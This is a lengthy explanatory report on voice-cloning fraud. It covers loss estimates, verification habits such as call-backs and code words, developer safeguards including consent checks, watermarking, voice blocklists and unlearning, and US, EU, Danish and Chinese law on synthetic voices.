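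Some of the largest figures are calculated from other figures. For example, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. The estimate builds on FBI data (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

The group's total and its estimate for cryptocurrency fraud are both about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, and its AI estimate is about seven times the FBI's $893 million. The group therefore seems to have assumed that AI-related fraud goes unreported at the same rate as any other kind. Its AI estimate isn't independent evidence, because it would rise or fall with every complaint that happened to mention AI.

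McAfee, a security firm, claims that three seconds of speech can produce a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. The claim is widely repeated, and Arshad also cites it, but companies that sell protection have an interest in alarming numbers. The percentage is hard to interpret without a score for real speech to compare it with, but three seconds is realistic.

### The case that cloning adds little

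These frauds are all older than good voice cloning. In 2017, the FBI described fake kidnapping calls from Mexico in which the victim heard a woman scream for help, probably a recording. The callers dialled strangers, so they couldn't have copied a particular child's voice. Fear and the demand for immediate payment were enough to convince some parents.

Scammers also still succeed in impersonating police without any sign of voice cloning. Herbet (2026), in *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say*, describes callers posing as officers in what Florida agencies called a resurfaced scam. Lindsay (2026), in *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam*, reports an October 2026 arrest over a $15,000 fraud that police linked to inmates of Georgia prisons. The summaries of both cases mention impersonation but not AI. Most people have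 never heard their local deputies speak, so cloning a deputy's voice may add little if the caller already sounds confident and uses a real officer's name.

The timing of the losses also gives the sceptics some support. Reported losses to impostors nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, but more than half of the increase came before cloning from a few seconds of speech was widely available. Earlier FTC figures put the losses at about $1.2 billion in 2020 and $2.6 billion in 2022, before VALL-E appeared.

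In the FBI's figures, AI-related complaints account for 0.9% of the losses to government impersonation. Even if the true share were ten times as high, more than 90% of the money would have gone to criminals who used no AI.

### The case that it adds a lot

Voice cloning changes which frauds are possible and how much they cost to carry out. A scam that uses a stranger's scream works only if the parent is too frightened to question it. With a recognisable voice, a scammer can make a calmer request, like the one for a credit card at a petrol station, and can overcome existing suspicion. The Arup worker doubted the first message but changed his mind when he saw and heard what appeared to be his colleagues.

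Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and consumer behaviour at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners accepted a clone as the original speaker about four times out of five.

Copying a voice also takes little money or effort. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, tested six popular cloning products in March 2025 and could easily clone a voice from public audio with four of them. Anyone can download several of the strongest models for free, and many people have posted recordings of themselves online.

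Low cost matters even if a clone is no more persuasive than a human caller. Suppose one call in 5,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000, an average of $1 per call. A person who makes six calls an hour would earn $6 an hour and probably give up. Software that costs ten cents per call would average 90 cents of profit on each, and it could make hundreds of calls at once. Fast speech generation also lets the software answer questions, which isn't possible with a recorded scream.

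So far, the cases above support the point about persuasion better than the point about scale. The group in the $129 million case allegedly approached thousands of companies, but by email, and at least one member played his part in person. The Biden call reached thousands of people, but it was a fixed recording. None of the cases above shows software holding large numbers of live conversations in cloned voices, although the models are fast enough to do so.

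In fraud, voice cloning seems to matter most when the victim knows the voice well and has time to doubt the request, as with a company payment, and least when the victim is terrified or has never heard the real person. Police could test this by recording, for every impersonation complaint, whether the victim knew the voice and whether any audio survives.

### What people can do

The most useful habit is to hang up and call the person back on a number known to be theirs. This works whether the voice is a clone, a mimic or a recording, and the listener doesn't have to hear the difference. It also works against spoofing, because a false number on the display doesn't redirect an outgoing call. Del Mastro learned the call was fake as soon as she rang her daughter.

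The phone number used to check a suspicious call has to come from somewhere other than that call. FTC (2026) advises people who get fake toll messages to use a phone number or website "you know is real" and ignore the contact details in the message. In the alleged $129 million fraud, employees who spoke to the lawyer might have thought they were checking the request, but the fake chief executive had sent them to him. A company can protect itself better by requiring a call to a number already in its records, and a second person's approval, before any large or unusual payment.

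Calling back can fail if the relative doesn't answer, and some callers forbid the victim to hang up. Someone else in the room can then make the call, or the victim can ask for a family code word. Hyun recommends agreeing on a word that only the victim and the relative know. The word should not appear in messages or on social media, and they should practice it occasionally because people may forget it in a panic.

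A question about a shared experience can also expose an impostor, and it needs no preparation. In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received a call in what seemed to be the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Bloomberg, the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Answers that are easy to find online, such as a birthday or a pet's name, are much less safe.

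The evidence for these habits is mainly individual cases like these and expert advice. A proper trial would have to measure how many frightened people remember the code word or the rule about calling back, which is hard to do ethically. Both habits are free, though, and a false alarm leads only to a short phone call. Listening for flaws is a weaker defence. Keeping a caller talking may help, as Barrington and colleagues suggest, but a clone could still pass this test.

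## What developers do to prevent misuse

Calling back and agreeing on a code word help people after someone has cloned a voice. Developers can act earlier by limiting who gets a model, checking that the speaker consents, marking the generated speech, or trying to make particular voices hard to copy. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the software, so they can stop working once it releases the model.

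### Whether to release the model

The most cautious choice is to publish the research without releasing the model, as Microsoft did with VALL-E 2 in 2024. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had no plans to give the public access, and that use with real speakers should require a procedure to confirm the speaker's approval and a model that detects the synthetic speech.

OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company first developed the model in late 2022, but in March 2024 still only a small group of partners could make custom voices with it. The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and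 monitored how partners used it. It also recommended phasing out voice login for bank accounts.

Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Alibaba did this with CosyVoice and Qwen3-TTS, as did the Spark-TTS team. VoxCPM2's developers released the weights, the code for further training and the tools to run the model, under a licence that allows commercial use. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* says the model needs about 8 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card and generates speech there about three times as fast as playback. The report leaves watermarking and clone detection to "future iterations", which will not change the copies people have already downloaded.

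Microsoft partly reversed its open release of *VibeVoice* (2025), which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. It released VibeVoice on 25 August and removed the TTS code eleven days later, saying it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no examples. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said the project would stay disabled until such use was "no longer possible". The current version omits that condition.

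The withdrawal was incomplete. In 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still listed the weights of a smaller version, with a download count of about 35,000. Microsoft no longer lists the larger version, but another user has uploaded a copy there. The copy's description still lists the original safeguards, which are a spoken disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. It also forbids impersonation without recorded consent. But Microsoft has no obvious way to log what people do on their own computers, and a licence condition is unlikely to stop someone already planning a fraud.

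### The arguments over open weights

Voice cloning has clear benefits. Chen and colleagues mention its value for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, and people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for speech. Doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using reference speech from a video she had recorded for a school project. A short old recording is enough, which matters because such a patient can no longer make a new one. Other partners used Voice Engine to translate videos in the speaker's own voice, and to give people who cannot speak a consistent voice in several languages.

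The doctors used a closed model, so these benefits don't depend on open weights. Open weights would, however, let a patient run the voice at home without sending recordings to a company, and keep using it if the company ended the service.

A stronger argument for openness is that researchers need models they can run. The makers of the MLAAD dataset can include speech from Spark-TTS, Qwen3-TTS and OmniVoice because they can run those models. The CodecFake+ team had to imitate the traces of closed systems such as VALL-E. People who design safeguards also need models to test them on. Two of the teams that have tried to make models forget a speaker used the public models F5-TTS and StyleTTS 2, while another had to train its own version of Meta's VoiceBox.

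The main argument against open weights is that a developer can't take them back, as with VibeVoice. A company that runs its own service can check for consent, close an account and give the police its records, but the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these things. A closed service can still fail to prevent misuse, as when ElevenLabs software was used to make the fake Biden call.

One developer's caution also has less effect once others publish comparable models. Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E 2 may have delayed some misuse, but people can now download several systems that clone voices at least as well by the usual measures.

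### Proof of consent

The weakest consent check is a box that users tick to confirm that they have the right to clone a voice. A stronger check requires the speaker to record a set statement, and software checks the words. The service then compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the reference speech and refuses to make the clone if they don't match.

When customers approved by OpenAI clone a voice from recordings, the speaker now has to read a fixed sentence aloud as a check. The sentence is available in 16 languages, and the check fails if the speaker departs from it at all. Any customer can create a new voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person. For its commercial service, Microsoft requires speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. OpenAI's sentence includes neither name,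 so the recording alone doesn't show whom the speaker agreed to work with.

Other services have asked for much less. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025) described what each of the six products in Consumer Reports' March 2025 test required.

| Service | Proof of consent | Account needs only a name or email address |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick box or similar | No |
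| Speechify | Tick box or similar | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick box or similar | Yes |
| Lovo | Tick box or similar | Yes |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | No |

The four products that made cloning easy were those without a spoken check. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse* concluded that these companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that the stricter checks were not foolproof. The test is more than a year and a half old, and some of the companies may have changed their rules since.

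A spoken consent check works only if the service can tell that the recording is genuine. The service needs to detect synthetic speech as well as match the recording to the reference voice, because speaker-verification models accept many clones. Consumer Reports recommends asking for a unique script, which the speaker is unlikely to have recorded before. OpenAI uses a fixed sentence, which doesn't offer this protection.

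Brookman also recommends that companies collect credit card details so they can trace fraudulent audio to a customer, and that they offer a tool that recognises their own output. He suggests blocking phrases common in scams. That could stop a crude ransom message, but a request to pay an invoice can look the same whether it is honest or fraudulent.

### Blocked voices

A service can also refuse to clone particular people. OpenAI has proposed a "no-go voice list" that would detect voices too similar to those of prominent figures. A service could do this by comparing the embedding of each new reference recording with those of all protected people, as in voice login, and rejecting the recording if any similarity score is above a threshold.

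The risk of blocking the wrong person grows with the length of the list. If a voice has a probability $p$ of wrongly matching any one of $N$ protected people, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one wrong match is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

A voice-cloning service can block recordings that match anyone on a list of protected people. If the list has 1,000 people, and an honest customer's recording has an independent one in 10,000 chance of falsely matching each of them, the service would turn away about 9.5% of honest customers. Raising the threshold for a match would reduce these mistakes but let through more recordings of the protected people.

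*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu et al., 2026) shows how badly a simple filter can work. The filter protected 15 speakers by replacing the reference speech with someone else's whenever a speaker verification model scored its similarity to any recording of a protected speaker above 0.86. The similarity between clones and reference speech fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for protected speakers, as intended, but it also fell from 0.89 to 0.68 for everyone else. Recordings of two different people scored about 0.68 with this model, so the filter had apparently replaced most of the recordings it should have left alone. The 0.86 threshold was the model's default, and a carefully tuned filter would probably do better.

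### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is a pattern in generated speech that people can't hear but a program can find. Most detectors of synthetic speech look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, and *NeuMark* (2026) warns that such detectors can get worse as generators improve. Developers add a watermark deliberately, so its detector can search for a known pattern.

AudioSeal, which Meta researchers published in 2024, is one of the best-known speech watermarks. A neural network generates a faint signal and adds it to the waveform (*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, 2026). The researchers trained the detector together with this network. The detector classifies each audio sample as marked or unmarked, so it can show which part of a recording carries the watermark.

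Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, give a fuller account of another system, Timbre Watermark, which hides a message in the spectrogram:

1. The system converts the speech into a spectrogram and stores the phase separately.
2. One network turns the message, a short string of bits, into a pattern that covers all frequencies. The system repeats this pattern for every moment of the recording.
3. Another network combines the pattern with the spectrogram to make a slightly altered version.
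4. The system puts the altered spectrogram and the original phase back together as a waveform.
5. To read the mark, the detector extracts the pattern at each moment, averages the results over time and converts the average back into bits.

Because the message runs through the whole recording, the detector can still read it after someone has cut out a part.

The networks have to learn to make the mark both inaudible and easy to read. Training minimises

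$$a\,D + b\,A + c\,(M_1 + M_2)$$

Here $D$ is the squared difference between the marked and the original waveform, and $A$ is high when a separate network can detect a mark in the speech. $M_1$ measures errors in the message after the training software has distorted the audio, and $M_2$ measures them without distortion. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each aim counts.

The detector checks for a watermark by counting how many bits match the expected message. Suppose the message has 16 bits, the detector accepts 15 or more matches, and unmarked speech produces random bits. The chance of a false alarm is $(1+16)/2^{16}$, or about 0.026%, which is about 260 in a million unmarked clips. With 32 bits and at least 30 matches, it would be $(1+32+496)/2^{32}$, or about one in eight million. A watermark could therefore make it practical to search a very large number of recordings for a few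 clones, if the clones carry it.

### What a watermark survives

Chernin and Fetaya built the watermark CRAW by improving Timbre Watermark. The table gives F1 scores for both on 200 clips. An F1 score combines the share of flagged clips that are actually watermarked with the share of watermarked clips that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Change to the audio | Timbre Watermark | CRAW |
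|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MP3 at 8,000 bits per second | 0.861 | 0.994 |
| Loss of frequencies above 2,000 hertz | 0.855 | 0.994 |
| EnCodec at 6,000 bits per second | 0.077 | 0.982 |
| FACodec | 0.029 | 0.982 |
| TiCodec, another neural codec | 0.029 | 0.838 |
| Heavy noise, then noise-removal software | 0.067 | 0.913 |

Timbre Watermark withstood ordinary processing well, even extreme MP3 compression, but almost disappeared when the speech passed through a neural codec. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) explains that watermarks hide information where people can't hear it, and neural codecs are designed to discard information that people don't need to hear. It adds that detectors can't reliably recover AudioSeal's mark after such a codec either. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking* is slightly more favourable,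 crediting AudioSeal with "a certain degree of robustness" to processing like EnCodec's.

This weakness matters even if nobody tries to remove the watermark, because calls and online platforms routinely process speech with codecs and noise removal. The codecs may increasingly be neural.

CRAW's developers overcame much of the problem by running speech through FACodec, NaturalSpeech 3's codec, during training. The watermark then also survived EnCodec, which they had not used in training. But it became more audible, and the score on PESQ, an automatic measure of sound quality that goes up to about 4.5, fell from 4.02 to 3.06.

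Three further changes brought the quality back to 4.01. The detector learned to give some moments more weight than others, so the mark no longer had to be equally strong everywhere. The system also removed the mark from the parts of the spectrogram where it harmed the sound most. Removing it made the message harder to read after the audio passed through a codec, so Chernin and Fetaya added an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits that let the detector correct errors.

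None of the 22 kinds of distortion in this comparison involves playing the speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it. That test would be important because re-recording greatly weakened the detector ARCAS.

### Why open weights weaken watermarks

AudioSeal, Timbre Watermark and CRAW all add a watermark to speech after a model has generated it. A company can apply this step to everything that leaves its servers, but someone who runs a model with open weights can skip it.

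Some newer methods build the watermark into the generator, so there is no separate step to skip. According to Chernin and Fetaya, these methods require developers to retrain or fine-tune the generator. Other researchers suspect that the resulting watermarks would be just as fragile as those added in a separate step. Anyone who downloads the generator can also train it further, which might weaken the watermark.

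A recording without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Watermarks are most useful for helping a company recognise its own output, for example when a bank or the police ask about a suspicious call. They can also help a company meet legal duties to label AI-generated audio.

### Recordings that clone badly

Speakers can also try to protect their voices from cloning by adding a small disturbance to a recording before publishing it. People should still recognise the speaker, but a cloning model should get the voice wrong.

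For a model with a speaker encoder $E$, a program can look for a disturbance $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the recording. The program moves the speaker embedding as far as it can from the true one, while the limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the disturbance quiet. This can work because a neural network may react strongly to tiny changes that people barely notice. A model that received the altered embedding would then produce a different voice.

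*De-AntiFake* (2025) tested three methods of protecting voices against six cloning methods and concluded that existing protection may fail to prevent cloning.

The protection may also fail in practice because it has to work against models that don't exist when the speaker publishes the recording. Many current models take in the voice in more than one form. CosyVoice, for example, uses both the reference's spectrogram and a speaker embedding, so a disturbance designed for one may not affect the other. Since three seconds of speech can be enough for a clone, a single unprotected clip can make the protection useless, even if somebody else posted it years ago.

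### Models that forget a speaker

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it can no longer do a particular thing. For other kinds of model, the standard solution is to retrain without the unwanted data. This hardly helps with zero-shot cloning, because the model can copy the voices of people who were never in its training data.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained a VoiceBox model to stop cloning the voices of ten speakers from its training data. Their best method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses the fact that VoiceBox speaks in a random voice when it has text but no reference speech. A copy of the original model generates sentences this way, and the new model learns to produce the same random-voice speech when it receives a recording of one of the ten speakers. The new model also continues its normal training on other speakers so that it can still clone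 them.

| Method | Similarity, ten speakers | Similarity, others | Word errors, ten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| New model trained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Training to avoid the original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Leaving the ten speakers out of training lowered the similarity between their clones and their real voices by only 0.021. Training the model to avoid its original output for these speakers hid their voices, but it made nearly half the words wrong and damaged other people's clones. Teacher-guided unlearning reduced similarity to about the level found between two different people's voices, while similarity for other speakers fell by only 0.018. Listeners rated the similarity of the forgotten voices at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. The method also worked for a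 speaker who was not in the training data, whose similarity score fell from 0.678 to 0.186.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a later test, which applied the same method to F5-TTS and compared it with the paper's own method, TruS.

| Method on F5-TTS | Similarity, ten speakers | Similarity, others | Training time on two graphics cards |
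|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.657 | 0.678 | |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 | None |

Here teacher-guided unlearning reduced voice similarity for other people almost as much as for the ten it was supposed to protect. Lee and colleagues used the original team's code, but the method competes with their own, and they may not have found its best settings. Still, the result shows that a method that works on one model may not work on another.

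TruS leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is generating speech. It first averages the model's internal activations for 30 other speakers. The difference between this average and the activations for the protected speaker gives a direction $S$, scaled to length 1, that represents what is distinctive about the voice. At selected steps, TruS replaces the activation $X$ with

$$X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S$$

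where $\alpha$ is 1.2. If the activation has a component of 5 in the direction $S$, the formula subtracts 6 and leaves -1. Everything at right angles to $S$ stays the same. Emotion survived almost unchanged in the researchers' test, with a similarity score of 0.723 compared with 0.732 for the original model.

For ten speakers outside the training data, TruS lowered speaker similarity from 0.668 to 0.488 and raised the word error rate from 2.0% to 3.3%. The generated speech still keeps much of the speaker's likeness. If the two teams' verification models are comparable, 0.488 is also far above the 0.169 that Kim and colleagues reached.

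TruS also has to detect when the reference speech belongs to a protected person, so it has the same matching problem as a list of blocked voices. A service that recognises a protected speaker could refuse the request instead. If the model's weights are open, a user could run it without TruS.

For these reasons, Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed the model's weights. They trained StyleTTS 2 to respond to a protected speaker's recording with the voice of a randomly chosen unprotected speaker. They report that this effectively suppressed cloning for up to 15 people. When they tried 100, they found that a model that no longer copies one protected person may produce a voice that resembles another protected person. This gets harder to avoid as the list grows, and they call it an open challenge.

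Even successful unlearning protects a person only from the model that was changed. Older copies and other companies' models can still clone the voice. Further training might also restore the changed model's ability to clone it, since Park and colleagues brought a model closer to a particular voice with just one recording.

Kim and colleagues also warn that a model that refuses to copy one person may refuse to copy others who sound similar, including someone who needs a replacement for their own voice. A developer also needs recordings of a voice to make a model forget it, so people who want this protection would have to give a sample of their voice to every developer whose model might copy them.

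## What the law requires

Tricking people out of money is a crime whether the voice on the phone is real or cloned, so most of the frauds described earlier were illegal long before VALL-E. Newer rules cover automated calls, the use of someone's voice without permission, unlabelled synthetic audio and the supply of cloning software, which ordinary fraud law leaves out. As of December 2026, several rules on calls and labels are in force, but two prominent bills that would give people a right over copies of their voice, one in the US Congress and one in Denmark, have not become law.

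### Phone calls

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that the term covers AI-generated voices. A telemarketer who uses one now needs the written consent of the person called. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even when a live agent controls the voice during the call.

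An FCC ruling puts robocalls with AI-generated voices under the same restrictions as older recorded calls, so a company can still make them to customers who have agreed, as the law firm Wiley points out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The headline of the FCC's announcement (2024) overstates the ruling by saying that AI-generated voices in robocalls had become illegal. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. State attorneys general can also act against the caller.

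The fake Biden call went out before this ruling, and the FCC punished it under another law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display a false number in order to defraud or harm people. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Steve Kramer, who had commissioned the call, $6 million. Because his offence was the false number, the Act would not apply to someone who used a cloned voice but displayed their own number.

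Kramer had 30 days to pay before the government turned to the Justice Department for collection, CyberScoop reported. Neither he nor the government has announced a payment. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made clear that an FCC fine has little force by itself. The Court upheld the FCC's system of fines because anyone who objects can refuse to pay and have a jury decide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the Justice Department must then sue, and the court considers liability from scratch. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) calls the FCC's order an "initial, non-binding finding".

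Such a lawsuit can succeed. The Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction* describes an earlier case against a man who placed thousands of harassing calls with false caller ID. The Biden call led to a quicker result against Lingo Telecom, the company that carried it. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million to settle with the FCC, according to Feiner, a reporter at The Verge.

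Phone fraudsters often work abroad and ignore American rules. Penalties for carriers partly address this problem, because a carrier has a business in the United States to protect, wherever its customers are. The penalties help less against a fraudulent call to one family, because a carrier has little reason to notice one call among millions.

The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a government body or a business, whether or not the impostor uses AI. Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today* notes that the rule lets the agency seek civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. The agency counted five cases in the rule's first year.

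The FTC's impersonation rule covers a scammer who imitates a sheriff's deputy's voice on the phone, but not one who imitates the voice of someone's daughter. In 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing voice cloning as a reason.

### A right to one's own voice

American copyright law protects a recording but not the voice in it. When two actors sued the voice-cloning company Lovo, a federal judge in New York, Paul Oetken, dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims in July 2025, partly because copyright in a recording doesn't cover a new recording that imitates it.

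The judge let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and consumer deception, and under a New York law against the commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. He awarded no damages, because he decided only that the actors had a case if their account was true. A company that sells clones of particular people's voices can therefore face claims under laws that don't mention AI.

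Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024. The act makes people liable if they publish someone's voice, or a simulation of it, knowing that the person has not agreed. Victims can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the use. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a violation is also a Class A misdemeanour, which in Tennessee can mean almost a year in jail.

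This definition doesn't mention computers. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* warns that it may therefore cover human imitators, such as singers in cover bands. The Act has a fair-use exemption for news, comment and criticism (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024), but a band that simply tries to sound like Elvis may be doing none of these.

The NO FAKES Act would create a comparable right across the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to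 introduce it again.

The committee's text, published by the U.S. Congress, would not apply to cover bands because it would protect people only against "computer-generated, highly realistic" copies of their voice or appearance. People could license such copies for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the voice could renew it for up to 70.

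The bill targets copies made available to the public, such as a fake song or advertisement. It probably wouldn't cover a ransom call to one parent. In the version first introduced, an individual would owe the victim $5,000 per work and most companies $25,000. An online platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. If the victim's losses and the violator's profits came to more, the violator would owe that amount instead. Under that version, telling the audience that the voice was AI-generated would not be a defence.

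Most of the opposition concerns free speech. The bill excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but a platform that receives a complaint has to decide quickly whether an exclusion applies. It may have to pay damages if it keeps an unlawful copy, but loses only one clip if it removes a lawful parody. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill, and that critics warned of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a clip can get it taken down.

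The sponsors responded with a procedure for contesting removals, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes as the most significant change in the 2026 version of the bill. The person who posted the clip can object, and the platform may restore it after at least 14 days unless the person depicted sues.

This only partly answers the objection. The platform can choose not to restore the clip, and a joke about an election may no longer be relevant after two weeks. The version first introduced also required the person contesting a complaint to sign in front of a notary, while the person complaining could sign electronically. However, it also discouraged abuse with a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false complaint.

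Denmark plans to add a similar right to its copyright law. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported the bill's introduction on 8 October 2026. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Under an earlier draft, the law would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

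Denmark's draft copyright rules would make it illegal to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone's voice or appearance without their consent (European Commission, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). The Danish government extended this protection to foreigners, and it would last for 50 years after death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Victims could report an imitation to online platforms as illegal content. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, platforms that ignore these reports could face fines under existing EU rules, but content removed in Denmark could stay visible in other countries.

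The Danish draft allows satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A government might want this limit because a labelled parody can spread without its label, as the fake Kamala Harris advertisement did. The limit is difficult to apply because someone has to judge how dangerous an imitation is, and under the Danish plan a platform would often have to do this first.

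### Labels on synthetic speech

The EU's AI Act allows synthetic speech but requires it to be identified as artificial. Under Article 50, a company that provides a speech generator must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and the marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake, which includes a realistic clone of a real person's voice, must disclose that it is artificial, unless they are acting in a private capacity.

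These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since late July, gave providers until 2 December to add the marks if their generators were already on the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The later deadline has only just passed, so regulators have had little time to enforce the marking duty.

Parody is treated more leniently here than under a takedown law. The maker of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work only has to disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comedy sketch wouldn't need a spoken warning over every line, and a credit at the end might be enough.

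Fraudsters will ignore disclosure rules, since nobody who fakes a kidnapping will announce that the voice is synthetic. But the provider adds the marks, so a fraudster who uses a commercial service gets marked audio whether he wants it or not. The police could later trace the recording to that service. The person who answers the phone can't hear the mark, though, and it helps during the call only if the phone company looks for it and it survives transmission.

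China requires synthetic content to carry both labels that people can hear or see and labels that software can read. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to online services that generate content and platforms that distribute it. For synthetic audio, the service must add a spoken notice or a distinctive sound at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or show a clear notice on the screen where people listen. It must also record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which service produced it. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and warn users about synthetic content.

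Customers can ask for audio without the audible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. Penalties come from existing laws, not from the measures themselves.

The audible notice could warn a listener directly, which a watermark can't do, but it is easy to cut out. Metadata disappears when someone plays the file over a phone line. Both systems are therefore more useful for honest companies, and for platforms sorting large numbers of uploads, than for stopping a determined impostor.

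According to the European Commission, French criminal law covers publishing synthetic audio of a person without their consent when the audio is neither obviously artificial nor labelled as such. A clear label can therefore make a clip lawful in France, while it would make no difference under the NO FAKES Act as introduced. The French rule leaves more room for parody, but it doesn't let a voice actor stop a competitor from selling a properly labelled clone.

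### Makers of cloning tools

These rules treat the supplier of a cloning model or service in quite different ways.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Suppliers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC impersonation rule | In force | No specific provision |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force | Those whose tool is mainly for producing a particular person's voice or likeness without permission |
| NO FAKES Act, US | Bill | Those whose tool is mainly for copying specific people without permission, or who promote it that way |
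| AI Act, EU | In force | Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, who must mark it |
| Labelling measures, China | In force | Online services that generate synthetic audio, which must label it |

The FTC's draft rule was broader and would have forbidden companies to provide the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonating a business or government body. Several commenters said the draft didn't explain when the ban would apply, and some wanted it limited to suppliers who knew about the misuse. The FTC left the clause out because it needed "further analysis", according to Legal Dive.

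The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a version of its impersonation rule that would cover companies that know, or have reason to know, that someone is using their product to harm consumers through impersonation. Such a rule would be easier to apply to services like those Consumer Reports tested, which can see their customers' accounts and receive complaints about them, than to developers who publish a model and never learn who downloads it.

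Chambers describes Tennessee's ELVIS Act as reaching developers and platforms, but the statute covers a tool only if its "primary purpose or function" is producing a "particular, identifiable individual's" photograph, voice or likeness. CosyVoice and OmniVoice copy whoever is in the reference speech, so it is hard to argue that their main purpose is to copy any particular person. A model fine-tuned to sound like one singer and shared without the singer's consent fits the description much better.

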